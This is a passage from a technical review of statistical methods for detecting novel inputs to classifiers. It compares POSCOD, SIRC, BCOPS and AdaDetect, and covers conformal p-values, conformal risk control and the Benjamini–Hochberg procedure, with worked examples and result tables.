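SIRC, the main baseline for these methods, multiplies the softmax score by a function of the novelty score, whereas POSCOD adds the two. Let v(x) be a novelty score that is higher for more unusual inputs, with mean m and standard deviation d on known inputs. Written as a rejection score, SIRC is

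r(x) · [1 + exp((v(x) − m − 3d) / d)].

The bracket is about 1.05 for an input with average novelty, 2 at three standard deviations above the mean, and 21 at six. Multiplying r(x) by the bracket can be a weakness when the classifier is confidently wrong about a novel input. If r(x) is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.2, the bracket must reach 200 before the system rejects the input, which requires a novelty score more than eight standard deviations above the mean.

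Franc and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet, using deployment samples in which half the images were novel. The table also shows POSCOD's results with a sample that was only 10% novel. It uses the same measure as the earlier table of their ImageNet results, with α = 0.5. Figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Novel images | POSCOD, 50% sample | SIRC with POSCOD's g(x) | SIRC with g(x) from an ordinary sigmoid | Best method using existing scores | POSCOD, 10% sample |
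|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 6.4 | 14.3 | 11.3 | 17.0 | 17.2 |
| NINCO | 7.4 | 12.7 | 9.3 | 13.0 | 12.4 |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 4.2 | 8.0 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| Textures | 4.4 | 10.5 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| OpenImage-O | 6.5 | 9.8 | 7.2 | 8.7 | 9.1 |

With the half-novel sample, POSCOD did best on every set. On SSB-Hard, its loss was less than half of SIRC's, 6.4 against 14.3. But in that comparison SIRC used the density ratio from the corrected sigmoid, which works poorly for it. With an ordinary sigmoid, SIRC improved on all five sets and almost matched POSCOD on plants.

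Much of SIRC's remaining disadvantage seems to come from its settings rather than the shape of its boundary. With g(x) learned from purely novel images, SIRC's loss on SSB-Hard was 13.2 with its standard settings but 6.6 with the best settings for the test images. The same tuning reduced the weighted sum's loss only from 6.1 to 5.9. A designer can't tune on the test images, so it helps that a formula gives nearly the right weight for the sum in advance.

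POSCOD's advantage also depends on how much novel inputs matter. At α = 0.1, POSCOD and SIRC both had a loss of 8.4 on SSB-Hard, and POSCOD's loss was slightly higher on NINCO (8.3 against 8.1). On the three far sets, POSCOD's loss was 0.2 to 0.9 points lower. With the losses used earlier and φ_min near 95%, an α of 0.1 means that about 10% of inputs in deployment are novel. A designer who expects that share and mostly near novelty may gain little from using POSCOD instead of SIRC.

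POSCOD did worse than some existing methods in one experiment in the paper's appendix, although the paper's summary describes it as consistently better. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 photographs as the novel inputs, POSCOD had a loss of 8.9, compared with 6.7 for the softmax score and 5.4 for a score based on the distance to the nearest training examples. POSCOD's loss would have been 5.1 with the best weight for the test images, so the wrong scale of its g(x) estimate was probably part of the problem. With house numbers as the novel inputs, which are much easier to tell from CIFAR-10 photographs, POSCOD had a loss of 0.4 and the best existing score had 3.1.

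### A sample with few novel inputs

When only 10% of the deployment sample was novel, POSCOD lost its advantage on SSB-Hard and OpenImage-O and kept only a small one on NINCO. It still did clearly better on plants and textures. The best existing method in each row was chosen by its results on the test images, so a designer without those results might have chosen a worse one.

A low share of novel inputs makes g(x) hard to learn, as the inputs x1 (g = 0.05) and x2 (g = 0.4) show. Suppose the known and deployed samples are the same size. If half of the deployed inputs are novel, the correct values of q(x) are 34% for x1 and 41% for x2. If only 10% are novel, they are 47.5% and 48.5%, so the second model must detect a difference of one percentage point. If it overestimates q(x) for x2 by one point, the estimate of g(x) rises from 0.4 to 0.46 at a share of 50%, but to 0.78 at a share of 10%.

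Plants and textures look so different from most ImageNet photographs that g(x) is either very large or close to zero, so such errors rarely change a decision. The researchers expect POSCOD to fail when the share of novel inputs in the sample is close to zero.

The size of the effect between these two shares is hard to trace. The paper reports results for samples with 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% novel images, but its 50% figures match its results from tuning the weight on the test images. In that comparison, the figures for rival methods that combine two scores are tuned too. The large apparent improvement from 40% to 50% is therefore not evidence that a half-novel sample works especially well. At 20%, POSCOD's loss on SSB-Hard was 13.9, already lower than the 17.0 of the best practical alternative.

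### When later novel inputs differ from the sample

In POSCOD's tests, the novel images in the deployment sample came from the same collections as those in the test set. For several collections, POSCOD split the images at random, using half for the deployment sample and half for the test set. The results therefore show how the method performs when later novel inputs resemble those in the deployment sample.

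Narasimhan and colleagues tested both matching and non-matching novel inputs for a CIFAR-100 classifier. The table below shows the non-matching test, in which the novel part of the sample consisted of random photographs. It compares their loss-based method with the version of their black-box rule that uses the L1 norm and learns only from known inputs. The loss measure is the same as in their earlier comparison of eleven methods, and lower is better.

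| Novel images in the test | Loss-based, different novelty in sample | Known inputs only | Loss-based, same novelty in sample | Known inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.289 | 0.223 | 0.221 | 0.196 |
| Places | 0.305 | 0.286 | 0.199 | 0.210 |
| LSUN scenes | 0.243 | 0.226 | 0.209 | 0.226 |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 0.187 | 0.294 | 0.215 | 0.223 |
| Textures | 0.249 | 0.241 | 0.218 | 0.318 |

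The loss-based method did better on four of the five sets when the novel images in the sample matched those in the test, but the rule that ignored the sample did better on four of the five when they differed. The researchers suggest that the mismatch led to poor estimates of the density ratio.

The share of novel images in the sample also differed, from 90% in the non-matching test to 10% in the matching one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the match. A lower share should make g(x) harder to learn, yet the loss-based method did relatively better in the matching test, which suggests that the kind of novelty matters a great deal. The losses are not directly comparable between the two tests. Even the softmax score, which doesn't use the sample, changed from 0.337 to 0.287 on Places and from 0.350 to 0.402 on textures.

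The non-learnability theorem explains why a mismatch can be so harmful. An unlabelled sample provides information only about the novel inputs it contains, not about other kinds that arrive later. In the example with 20 groups, suppose the novel inputs resemble group 3 when the designer collects the sample, but later resemble group 7. The system keeps rejecting group 3, so φ is still 95%, but ρ rises from 0 to 100%.

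A more recent sample would correct this, but it would require retraining the second model. Until then, a novelty score learned from known inputs may be a useful backup, because it does not depend on which novel inputs arrived first.

The best rule in the example also has a drawback that the average φ does not show. It accepts 95% of known inputs but rejects every one from the affected group. Narasimhan and colleagues mention a similar limitation, that improving overall results may worsen results for smaller subgroups. If the groups are hospitals or groups of people, a designer may want to check φ separately for each.

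### Related methods

*Semantically coherent* out-of-distribution detection, or SCOOD, also starts from labelled known inputs and an unlabelled mixture. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) aims to reject novel inputs and classify known ones correctly. The problem explicitly allows the novel classes in the test to differ from those in the unlabelled data, the mismatch that caused trouble for the loss-based method. The goal doesn't include rejecting known inputs that the classifier would probably get wrong, so a combined rejector would still need r(x).

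SAL ("separate and learn"), first published in 2024, tries to remove the known inputs from the unlabelled sample before training, whereas POSCOD corrects for them mathematically. SAL selects candidate novel inputs from the sample, then trains a detector to distinguish them from the labelled known inputs. A chapter on SAL in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) gives bounds on the errors in both steps.

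If no deployment sample exists yet, a designer can generate artificial novel inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) does this for text. The researchers trained the language model Llama-2 7B to label texts "positive", "negative" or "neutral", with "neutral" reserved for novel text. They tested it on selective classification with novel texts close in meaning to the known ones, and it had the lowest area under the risk curve in their main comparison. The method relies on the artificial texts resembling the novel inputs that actually arrive.

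## Conformal thresholds that limit wrongful rejection

An unlabelled sample may contain too few novel inputs, or the wrong kind, to learn a good score from. Even with a poor score, a calibration set of known inputs is enough to limit how many known inputs the system rejects. POSCOD does this approximately by accepting a chosen fraction of the known inputs it has. Conformal calibration uses only the ranks of the scores and guarantees the limit for calibration sets of any size.

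### The p-value and its guarantee

Take any rejection score, such as the weighted sum of r(x) and g(x), that is higher for inputs the system should reject first. Suppose that the calibration set contains n known inputs and that k of them score at least as high as a new input. The conformal p-value of the new input is

(k + 1) / (n + 1).

The p-value of a new input is small when few calibration inputs score at least as high as the new input. The system rejects the input if the p-value is at most α, a limit the designer chooses.

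The guarantee requires the calibration inputs and a new known input to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that draws without replacement from a fixed collection are also exchangeable, so independence is not necessary.

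The proof starts with the case of no ties, where the score of a known new input is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. A p-value of at most α means that this score is among the m highest, where m is α(n + 1) rounded down. This has probability m/(n + 1), which is at most α. Ties can only raise the p-value, so they cannot make wrongful rejection more likely.

The proof concerns only known inputs, so it does not involve π, the share of novel inputs. At α = 5%, a known input has at most a 5% chance of rejection, whether 1% or 90% of the other inputs are novel. In the earlier notation, the known acceptance rate φ is at least 1 − α.

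With 999 calibration inputs and α = 5%, α(n + 1) is 50, so the system rejects a new input if its score is above the 50th highest calibration score. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator of the p-value hardly matters here, but it does in small samples. With 20 calibration inputs, a designer might set the threshold at the 19th lowest score, because 19 is 95% of 20. That threshold wrongly rejects 2/21, or 9.5%, of known inputs on average. The conformal threshold, which is the highest of the 20 scores, wrongly rejects 4.8%. With fewer than 19 calibration inputs, the p-value is always above 5%, so the system accepts every input.

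### A guarantee for the calibration set in hand

The 5% limit holds on average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. The threshold from any one set may be too low or too high, and that same threshold is then applied to every later input.

The size of this error can be calculated from the fraction of all known inputs that score higher than each calibration input. If the inputs are independent draws, these fractions are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the true rate of wrongful rejection is the 50th smallest of the 999. This rate follows a Beta(50, 950) distribution, which has a mean of 5% and a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 / 1,001, so its standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points. The true rate is between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of calibration sets, and above 5% for nearly half of all calibration sets.

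Bates, Candès and colleagues note in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2022) that the relative spread of the true wrongful rejection rate shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of nα, where n is the number of calibration inputs and α is the limit on that rate. Stricter limits therefore need more data. At α = 1%, even 1,600 calibration inputs leave a real possibility that the true rate is above 1.5%.

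A stricter cut-off makes the true rate of wrongful rejection more likely to stay at or below α. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, use the Beta distributions to find the highest cut-off that achieves this with probability at least 1 − δ. For 999 calibration inputs, α = 5% and δ = 10%, the cut-off is 4.1%, so the threshold moves from the 50th highest calibration score to the 41st. The system then wrongly rejects 4.1% of known inputs on average, and the rate exceeds 5% for at most one calibration set in ten.

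Their method combines up to 24 novelty scores. It converts each score into its rank among the training inputs, then into a z-value, the position on a standard bell curve with the same rank. A very negative z-value means the input looks unusual by that score. The evidence of novelty grows with the square of a negative z-value, while a positive one offsets it only slightly, so one very unusual score can outweigh several normal ones. The method combines the z-values as if the scores were independent. They are not, but the guarantee still holds because the conformal step treats the combined result as a single score and calibrates it on separate known inputs.

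The 4.1% cut-off is valid for a single limit chosen in advance. A designer may want to adjust the threshold later, perhaps after seeing how much work the rejections create. Bates and colleagues construct p-values that, with probability 1 − δ, are valid at every cut-off at once. They find numbers b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with that probability, the i-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 is at most bᵢ for every i. They then replace a p-value of i/(n + 1) with bᵢ.

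The first version from Bates and colleagues, based on the Simes inequality, raises a p-value of 2.5% to about 3.8% with 1,000 calibration inputs and δ = 10%. With 999 inputs, an adjusted p-value is at most 5% only if the original was at most 3.3%. Being free to choose the limit later therefore lowers the average rate of wrongful rejection from 4.1% to 3.3%, so the system will probably accept more novel inputs. The Simes version also stays too strict in large samples, where it uses at most about three quarters of a 5% allowance. Their second version calculates the adjustment by simulation and avoids this loss.

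Both stronger guarantees require independent draws. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that exchangeability alone does not ensure that the empirical distribution of the calibration scores approaches their true distribution as the sample grows.

### Which known inputs to calibrate on

For a combined rejector, "wrongful rejection" can mean rejecting any known input, or only rejecting a known input that the classifier would have labelled correctly. The designer can limit either kind by choosing which inputs go into the calibration set.

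Calibrating on all known inputs limits the fraction of known inputs that the system rejects, while calibrating only on those the classifier labels correctly limits the fraction of correct answers that it rejects. The same proof covers both cases because, once the classifier is fixed, whether its answer is correct depends only on the input and its true label. The correctly classified calibration inputs are therefore a sample from the distribution of all correctly classified known inputs, and the score of a new input from that distribution is equally likely to have any rank among theirs.

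Both guarantees hold for any score fixed before calibration. If the designer uses the calibration set to choose the weight on g(x), fit SIRC's curve or pick the better of two scores, the ranks are no longer uniform and the guarantees fail, so those choices need separate data.

In an invented example of the difference, the classifier labels 940 of 1,000 known inputs correctly, and its errors tend to have high scores. The designer sets α at 5% in both cases.

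| Calibration inputs | Correct answers rejected | Errors rejected | Known inputs rejected | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All known inputs | 20 of 940 (2.1%) | 30 of 60 | 5.0% | 3.2% |
| Correctly classified only | 47 of 940 (5.0%) | 42 of 60 | 8.9% | 2.0% |

Leaving the errors out of the calibration set lowers the threshold, because they had many of the highest scores. The system then rejects more errors, but it also sends reviewers almost twice as many known inputs.

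Calibrating on all known inputs suits a promise about service or workload, such as a door that must admit staff on 95% of attempts. It doesn't require class labels, only inputs that are certain to be known. Calibrating on correct answers suits a system where rejecting an error is a success and the designer mainly wants to avoid rejecting correct answers. This method requires labels and limits the workload only indirectly. If the classifier's error rate is e, the system may reject up to e + α(1 − e) of known inputs, which is 10.7% in the example.

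Neither choice accounts for the losses. With the earlier loss of 0.2 per rejected known input, the lower threshold in the table is better on known inputs. It rejects 39 more of them, which adds 7.8 to the total loss, but it avoids 12 errors, which reduces the loss by 12. With a loss of 0.4 per rejection, it would be worse.

### No limit on accepted novel inputs

A score that is just a random number also satisfies the guarantee. It rejects 5% of known inputs and 5% of novel ones, so the novel acceptance rate ρ is 95%. The p-value controls only φ, and ρ depends on how well the score separates known inputs from the novel ones that arrive.

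Reehorst and Schniter's results show how much ρ can vary. They trained their networks on CIFAR-10 photographs and compared scores at thresholds that wrongly rejected 5% of known inputs. The table shows the fraction of novel images accepted.

| Novel images | Softmax score | 24 combined scores |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 25.1% | 0.7% |
| LSUN scenes | 59.4% | 4.6% |
| ImageNet | 61.3% | 4.3% |
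| CIFAR-100 | 67.4% | 45.7% |

With the combined score, the same 5% limit lets through fewer than one in a hundred house-number images but almost half of the CIFAR-100 images. The researchers set these thresholds on the test images, so the table is evidence about the scores but does not test the guarantee.

A small p-value also does not mean that an input is probably novel. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a robot safety filter calibrated only on familiar situations. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee covers only those situations, but it concludes that anything above the threshold can be "reliably classified as OOD" because familiar situations rarely score so high. That does not follow when novel inputs are rare. If only 1% of inputs are novel, for example, most of the inputs that rule A rejects are known. Limiting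 the fraction of false alarms among flagged inputs requires a procedure that evaluates a whole batch together.

### Bounding errors on known inputs

Conformal risk control extends the method from wrongful rejections to other losses. It can limit the fraction of known inputs that the system accepts and misclassifies. This fraction never rises as the rejection rule becomes stricter, which conformal risk control requires.

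If the limit is α, the designer uses the most lenient threshold for which

(accepted errors in the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 calibration inputs and a limit of 2%, the threshold may let through at most 19 errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the guarantee by supposing that the calibration set also includes the new input and its label. They take the most lenient threshold that keeps the average loss over all n + 1 inputs at or below α. By exchangeability, the new input's expected loss at this threshold is also at most α. The real threshold is at least as strict, because its calculation counts the new input as an accepted error. A stricter threshold can't increase the loss, so the real threshold also meets the limit.

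The system can meet this limit by rejecting nearly everything, so a designer may prefer to limit the selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted known inputs. But a stricter rule can raise the selective risk if the additional inputs it rejects would mostly have been classified correctly, and the proof then fails.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) assigns each known input a loss of 1 if the system accepts and misclassifies it, 0 if the system accepts and correctly labels it, and α if the system rejects it. The average loss is at most α exactly when errors make up at most a fraction α of accepted known inputs. A stricter threshold can lower or raise this average, because it changes some losses from 1 to α and others from 0 to α.

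The guarantee then has an extra error term. Let K be the largest number of places by which the threshold moves along the sorted calibration scores when the designer removes one input. The selective risk is at most

α + 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1),

where E[K] is the average of K. If the score ranks errors well, removing one input barely moves the threshold. If the error rate stays close to α over a wide range of thresholds, one input can move it a long way, and the guarantee becomes weak.

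Angelopoulos tested the method on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%. The estimated error term was only 0.006. Accuracy on accepted images was just below 90% without a correction and slightly above 90% with one. An older method called Learn-then-Test, which guarantees with 90% probability that the threshold chosen from a given calibration set meets the target, was much more conservative, and its results varied more. The correction uses an estimate obtained by resampling the calibration set, and Angelopoulos leaves it to future work to prove that this estimate is reliable.

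Related methods set two thresholds together. In *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025), one threshold determines which inputs to accept and the other determines how many possible labels to list for each. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) chooses an acceptance threshold and a risk setting from a grid of candidates, and assumes that the data are drawn independently from one distribution.

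### Why the bound does not cover all accepted inputs

A calibration set that contains only known inputs cannot usefully bound the fraction of faults among accepted inputs, because that fraction also depends on how many novel inputs the system accepts in use. The same calibration set is compatible with a fraction equal to the selective risk, if no novel inputs arrive, and with one close to 100%, if most inputs are novel and the system accepts them all.

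Rule A shows what is missing. It accepts 95% of known inputs, with a selective risk of 4%. By the formula for F, the fraction of faults among accepted inputs, F is at most 10% only if

ρ · π / (1 − π) ≤ 0.95 × (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.90 = 0.063.

When ρ is 30%, this gives the same 17% limit on the share π as before. If the designer knows nothing about ρ and has to allow for 100%, the limit falls to about 6%. Both cases require some limit on π.

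If someone labels a random sample of inputs from deployment and marks the novel ones, the designer can apply risk control to that sample, counting accepted novel inputs as errors. The designer then doesn't need to know π and ρ separately, because their combined effect is measured directly. The result applies only while the mix of inputs stays the same.

### Using unlabelled inputs to detect more novelty

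Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, combine conformal calibration with an unlabelled deployment sample. Their method, BCOPS (balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets), returns a set of plausible labels instead of one. An empty set means that the input fits none of the known classes. The method works as follows:

1. Split the labelled known inputs and the deployment sample into two halves each.
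2. For each class, train a model on one half of the data to distinguish that class from the deployment sample.
3. Use the model's output as a score for the other half, and calculate a p-value for each deployed input by comparing it with known inputs of that class.
4. Include the class in the set unless the p-value is too small. Then swap the halves and repeat.

The deployed inputs also help train the models, so the data are split in half and each model scores only the half it was not trained on. This keeps the scores exchangeable.

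For every class, the prediction set includes the correct label for at least a fraction 1 − α of that class's inputs. The system therefore returns an empty set for at most a fraction α of each class, even if the mix of classes changes. If the system also rejects ambiguous inputs, whose sets contain two or more labels, it can reject more than a fraction α of known inputs.

In one of Guan and Tibshirani's simulations, each input has ten features. The two known classes differ only in the first feature, and the novel inputs, a third of the test data, differ from both classes in the second. They compared BCOPS with two other methods, all at α = 5%. One accepts inputs where a class is dense, and the other only compares the known classes with each other.

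| Method | Novel inputs rejected | Known inputs given only the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Density of each class | 46% | 57% |
| Comparison between known classes | 20% | 94% |
| BCOPS | 84% | 95% |

The comparison between known classes relies on the feature that separates them, and the novel inputs look like one of the known classes on that feature. The density method uses all ten features without singling any out. BCOPS can learn from the deployment sample that the second feature matters.

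In a test on handwritten digits, 0 to 5 were the known classes and 6 to 9 were the novel ones. BCOPS handled the novel digits best. On the known digits, it did slightly worse than the method that compares the known classes with each other, but both did much better than the density method.

If later novel inputs differ from those in the sample, BCOPS, like POSCOD, may accept most of them, but the limit on wrongful rejection still holds.

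Guan and Tibshirani also estimate the false labelling rate, the expected fraction of novel inputs among the inputs that receive at least one label. Let N be the number of deployed inputs and L the number that receive a label. For each class j, let π_j be its estimated share of the deployed inputs and γ_j the fraction of its known inputs that receive an empty set. The estimate is

[L − N · Σ_j π_j · (1 − γ_j)] / L.

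The sum is the expected number of known inputs that receive a label, so the numerator is the number of labelled inputs left over. Suppose that 90% of 1,000 deployed inputs are known, that 95% of those known inputs receive a label, and that 885 inputs receive a label in total. Then 855 of the labelled inputs are known and the other 30 must be novel, so the false labelling rate is 30/885, or 3.4%. This rate excludes misclassified known inputs, so it is lower than F.

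To estimate the class shares, the method finds a region of typical inputs for each class, measures how often inputs from each known class and from the deployment sample fall in each region, and solves the resulting equations. It assumes that novel inputs never fall in these regions. By default, each region holds about 80% of its class, so this assumption is hard to meet when novel inputs resemble known classes. As with F, overestimating the known share makes the result too low. In the example, an estimate of 91.4% instead of 90% would lower the result from 3.4% to 1.9%.

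In the tests with handwritten digits, the estimates were reasonably close to the true rates. In a test with about 180,000 network connections, 3.5% of which were attacks of unseen kinds, BCOPS rejected an estimated 95% of the unseen attacks with wrongful rejection limited to 0.05%.

### When known inputs change

If known inputs drift after calibration, they are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set. In the earlier example, the new camera caused this kind of drift and raised wrongful rejections from 5% to 13%. More calibration data from the old camera would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the threshold for the old camera's inputs.

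If the designer knows how the distribution of known inputs has changed, weights can restore the guarantee. Each calibration input receives a weight w_i equal to how much more common such known inputs are now than at calibration. The p-value becomes

(total weight of calibration inputs with scores at least as high + w_new) / (total weight of all calibration inputs + w_new),

where w_new is the weight of the new input. Suppose that the calibration set is half lions and half tigers, but tigers make up 90% of known inputs in use. Each tiger receives a weight of 1.8 and each lion 0.2. The class of the new input is unknown, but using the larger weight, 1.8, is safe because it can only raise the p-value.

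Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if the weights are correct and every input possible under the new distribution was also possible under the old one. The second condition excludes a scanner whose images are unlike any in the calibration set.

Novel inputs make the weights hard to estimate. Comparing the whole deployment sample with the calibration set gives (1 − π) + π · g(x), not the change in known inputs. Calibration inputs that resemble novel ones then get too much weight, which raises the threshold and lets more novel inputs through. If only the class mix has changed, the designer can instead base the weights on class shares estimated by a method that allows for a novel class, such as PULSE.

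Class-conditional calibration does not require reweighting when the class mix changes. As in BCOPS, the designer calculates a separate p-value for each class and rejects an input as novel only if every p-value is at most α. This limits the wrongful rejection rate to α for each class, and therefore for any mix of classes. Guarrera and colleagues' thresholds do not give this guarantee because they depend on the predicted class, which may be wrong. But a novel input must look unusual for every class to be rejected, so the system may accept more novel inputs.

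Each class also needs its own calibration inputs. With ten inputs in a class, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or 9%, so the system can never exclude that class at α = 5%. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) used conformal p-values to detect novel images and got good results on coloured digits, with about 600 calibration images per class. Performance dropped sharply on dog breeds and on industrial parts, which had fewer than 1,400 training images in total. The researchers suggest that coarse p-values from small calibration sets caused the drop.

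Class-conditional calibration does not help if the inputs within a class change, for example because a lens gets dirty. The designer then needs new calibration inputs from the changed conditions, and someone has to check that none of them are novel. For α = 5%, 19 inputs are enough to keep the rate of wrongful rejection at or below α on average. But with only 19, the true rate has a standard deviation of almost 5 percentage points, so the designer should keep collecting them.

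## Limiting false alarms in a batch of inputs

A 5% limit on wrongful rejection applies to each known input separately. It doesn't limit the share of a reviewer's time spent on false alarms, which are known inputs that the system flags as novel. Suppose the system receives 1,000 inputs and flags 5% of the known ones and 70% of the novel ones. If 1% of the inputs are novel, it flags about 50 known inputs and 7 novel ones, so about 88% of the flagged inputs are false alarms. If 30% are novel, it flags 35 known inputs and 210 novel ones, so about 14% of the flagged inputs are false alarms.

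Any fixed limit on each input's p-value suits only some shares of novel inputs. This includes a lowered limit, which *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes as a natural reaction to too many false alarms. Suppose a fraction t^0.12 of novel inputs have a conformal p-value of t or less (about 70% at t = 5%). When 1% of inputs are novel, a limit of 0.1% keeps false alarms below a fifth of the flagged inputs. When 30% are novel, the same limit produces almost no false alarms but misses 56% of the novel inputs.

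The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected fraction of false alarms among the flagged inputs, where a batch with no flagged inputs counts as zero. Bates and colleagues give the example of a financial firm that flags unusual transactions. Each flag may require a manual review and a call to the customer, so the firm wants few of its flags to be false alarms. In this section, α is the limit on the FDR, not on the probability of wrongly rejecting each known input.

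### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard way to limit this rate in 1995. For a batch of m inputs, it works as follows:

1. Calculate a p-value for each input and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with 2α/m, and in general the k-th smallest with kα/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below its limit.
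4. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values, or none if no p-value meets its limit.

Suppose a batch has ten inputs, α is 10%, and the four smallest p-values are 0.002, 0.023, 0.028 and 0.150. Their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The third p-value is the last to meet its limit, so the system flags the inputs with the three smallest p-values. These include the second, although its p-value is above its limit.

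For each possible threshold t, the procedure in effect estimates the fraction of rejections that are false alarms. Even if all m inputs are known, only about mt of them should have p-values of t or less. Dividing mt by the number of inputs with p-values that small therefore gives a cautious estimate, and the procedure uses the highest threshold at which this estimate is at most α. When a batch contains many novel inputs, more p-values are small, so the estimate falls and the threshold rises. The calculation doesn't use π, the share of novel inputs.

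The table shows the result for the curve t^0.12 with α = 10%, assuming a very large batch and calibration set.

| Share of novel inputs π | False alarms with a fixed 5% threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Novel inputs flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88% | 0.04% | 40% | 9.9% |
| 10% | 39% | 0.6% | 54% | 9.0% |
| 30% | 14% | 2.0% | 63% | 7.0% |

### Why conformal p-values work

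The last column equals (1 − π)α, where π is the share of novel inputs in the batch. For conformal p-values, this is also the general upper limit on the expected fraction of flagged inputs that are false alarms. If the procedure flags k of the m inputs in the batch, each false alarm adds 1/k to that fraction, and a known input has at most a kα/m chance of a p-value low enough to be flagged. Multiplying the two gives at most α/m per known input, so the (1 − π)m known inputs together contribute at most (1 − π)α.

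This argument treats k as a constant, but k depends on the p-values. The p-values also depend on one another because they share a calibration set. If its scores happen to be low, every p-value in the batch tends to be too small. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this dependence is positive, which is enough for the limit to hold. They add one known input from the batch to the calibration set and rank the other batch inputs by score against this larger set. Those ranks are independent of the added input's p-value. Removing the added input lowers another input's count of higher scores by one only if the added input ranks above it. A higher p-value for the added input means that its score is lower, so the other p-values can only rise or stay the same.

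Fisher's combination test can fail on the same p-values. It multiplies them together to test whether a batch contains any novel inputs. Bates and colleagues calculated that, with a batch three times the size of a large calibration set, the test gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time at a nominal error rate of 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can also fail under other kinds of dependence. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026) proves this for correlated measurements that follow bell curves, when a deviation in either direction counts as unusual. Earlier researchers had conjectured the opposite.

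Weighted conformal p-values, which correct for a known change in the known inputs, do not always have the positive dependence. In one calculation in *Almost Controlled* (2026), the false discovery rate reached 1.11 times its nominal level. Ignoring a large change can raise the rate much more. In *Beyond Validity*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) tested the ordinary procedure on shifted data, and its median false discovery rate reached 2.48 times the nominal level.

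### Storey's correction

When 30% of inputs are novel, a designer who allows 10% false alarms gets only 7%, and the system misses some novel inputs unnecessarily. If the designer knew π, running the procedure at α/(1 − π) would remove this excess caution. John Storey's method instead estimates the known proportion, 1 − π, from the large p-values:

(1 + number of p-values at or above λ) / (m(1 − λ)).

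Here λ is a cut-off that the designer chooses, such as 0.5. Half of the known inputs should have p-values above 0.5, but few novel ones should. In a batch of 1,000 with 300 novel inputs, about 350 known inputs and 24 novel ones (on the t^0.12 curve) have p-values above 0.5. The estimated share of known inputs is 375/500 = 75%, so the designer runs the procedure at 0.10/0.75 = 13.3%. The system then flags 65% of novel inputs instead of 63%, and the false discovery rate rises from 7.0% to 9.3%.

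This is the region-counting estimate, with the inputs above λ as the region. Like other such estimates, it tends to underestimate the share of novel inputs, here giving 25% instead of 30%. An underestimate only makes the procedure more cautious. Bates and colleagues proved that the corrected procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below α with conformal p-values if λ is a suitable multiple of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration inputs. The correction helps little when novel inputs are rare, because 1 − π is then close to 1.

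### Learning the score from the batch

The score can also use information from the unlabelled batch. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee*, propose a method called AdaDetect:

1. Divide the known inputs into a training part and a calibration part.
2. Mix the calibration part with the unlabelled batch, and train a classifier to distinguish the training part from this mixture.
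3. Use the classifier's estimated probability that an input belongs to the mixture as its novelty score, and calculate a p-value for each input in the batch from the calibration scores.
4. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

Unlike BCOPS, AdaDetect trains its classifier on the same inputs that it later scores. It treats calibration and batch inputs identically in training, so any overfitting distorts the scores of the calibration inputs and the known batch inputs in the same way. Their ranks therefore remain exchangeable, and the false discovery rate is at most (1 − π)α even if the classifier is poor.

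The best score for AdaDetect, as for other novelty detectors, is the density ratio g(x). Marandon and colleagues proved that any increasing function of g(x) is equally good, and the ideal classifier's output is one. AdaDetect therefore doesn't need POSCOD's corrected sigmoid. But it only detects novel inputs and doesn't use r(x).

In one of their simulations, a single random disturbance shifted every measurement, known and novel alike. AdaDetect with Storey's correction kept false alarms within its limit however strong the disturbance was, because the ranks did not change. P-values calculated from the true distribution of known inputs led to far too many false alarms when the disturbance was strong. AdaDetect has this advantage only when the calibration inputs share the disturbance, so it would not help if a camera lens got dirty after calibration. The guarantee also covers only the batch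 used in training the score, so a later batch needs new training or fresh calibration inputs.

### When the procedure can flag nothing

A conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1). To flag k inputs, the procedure needs at least k p-values at or below kα/m, which is possible only if

k ≥ m / (α(n + 1)).

With 1,000 calibration inputs, a batch of 1,000 and α = 10%, the right-hand side is 9.99, so the system flags either no inputs or at least ten. Five novel inputs in the batch can't trigger a flag on their own, even if each scores higher than every calibration input, because at least five known inputs would have to score that high too. Hennhöfer and Preisach calculated that, on average, even a perfect score would flag only 3.1% of the novel inputs in this case. With ten novel inputs in the batch, it would flag them all.

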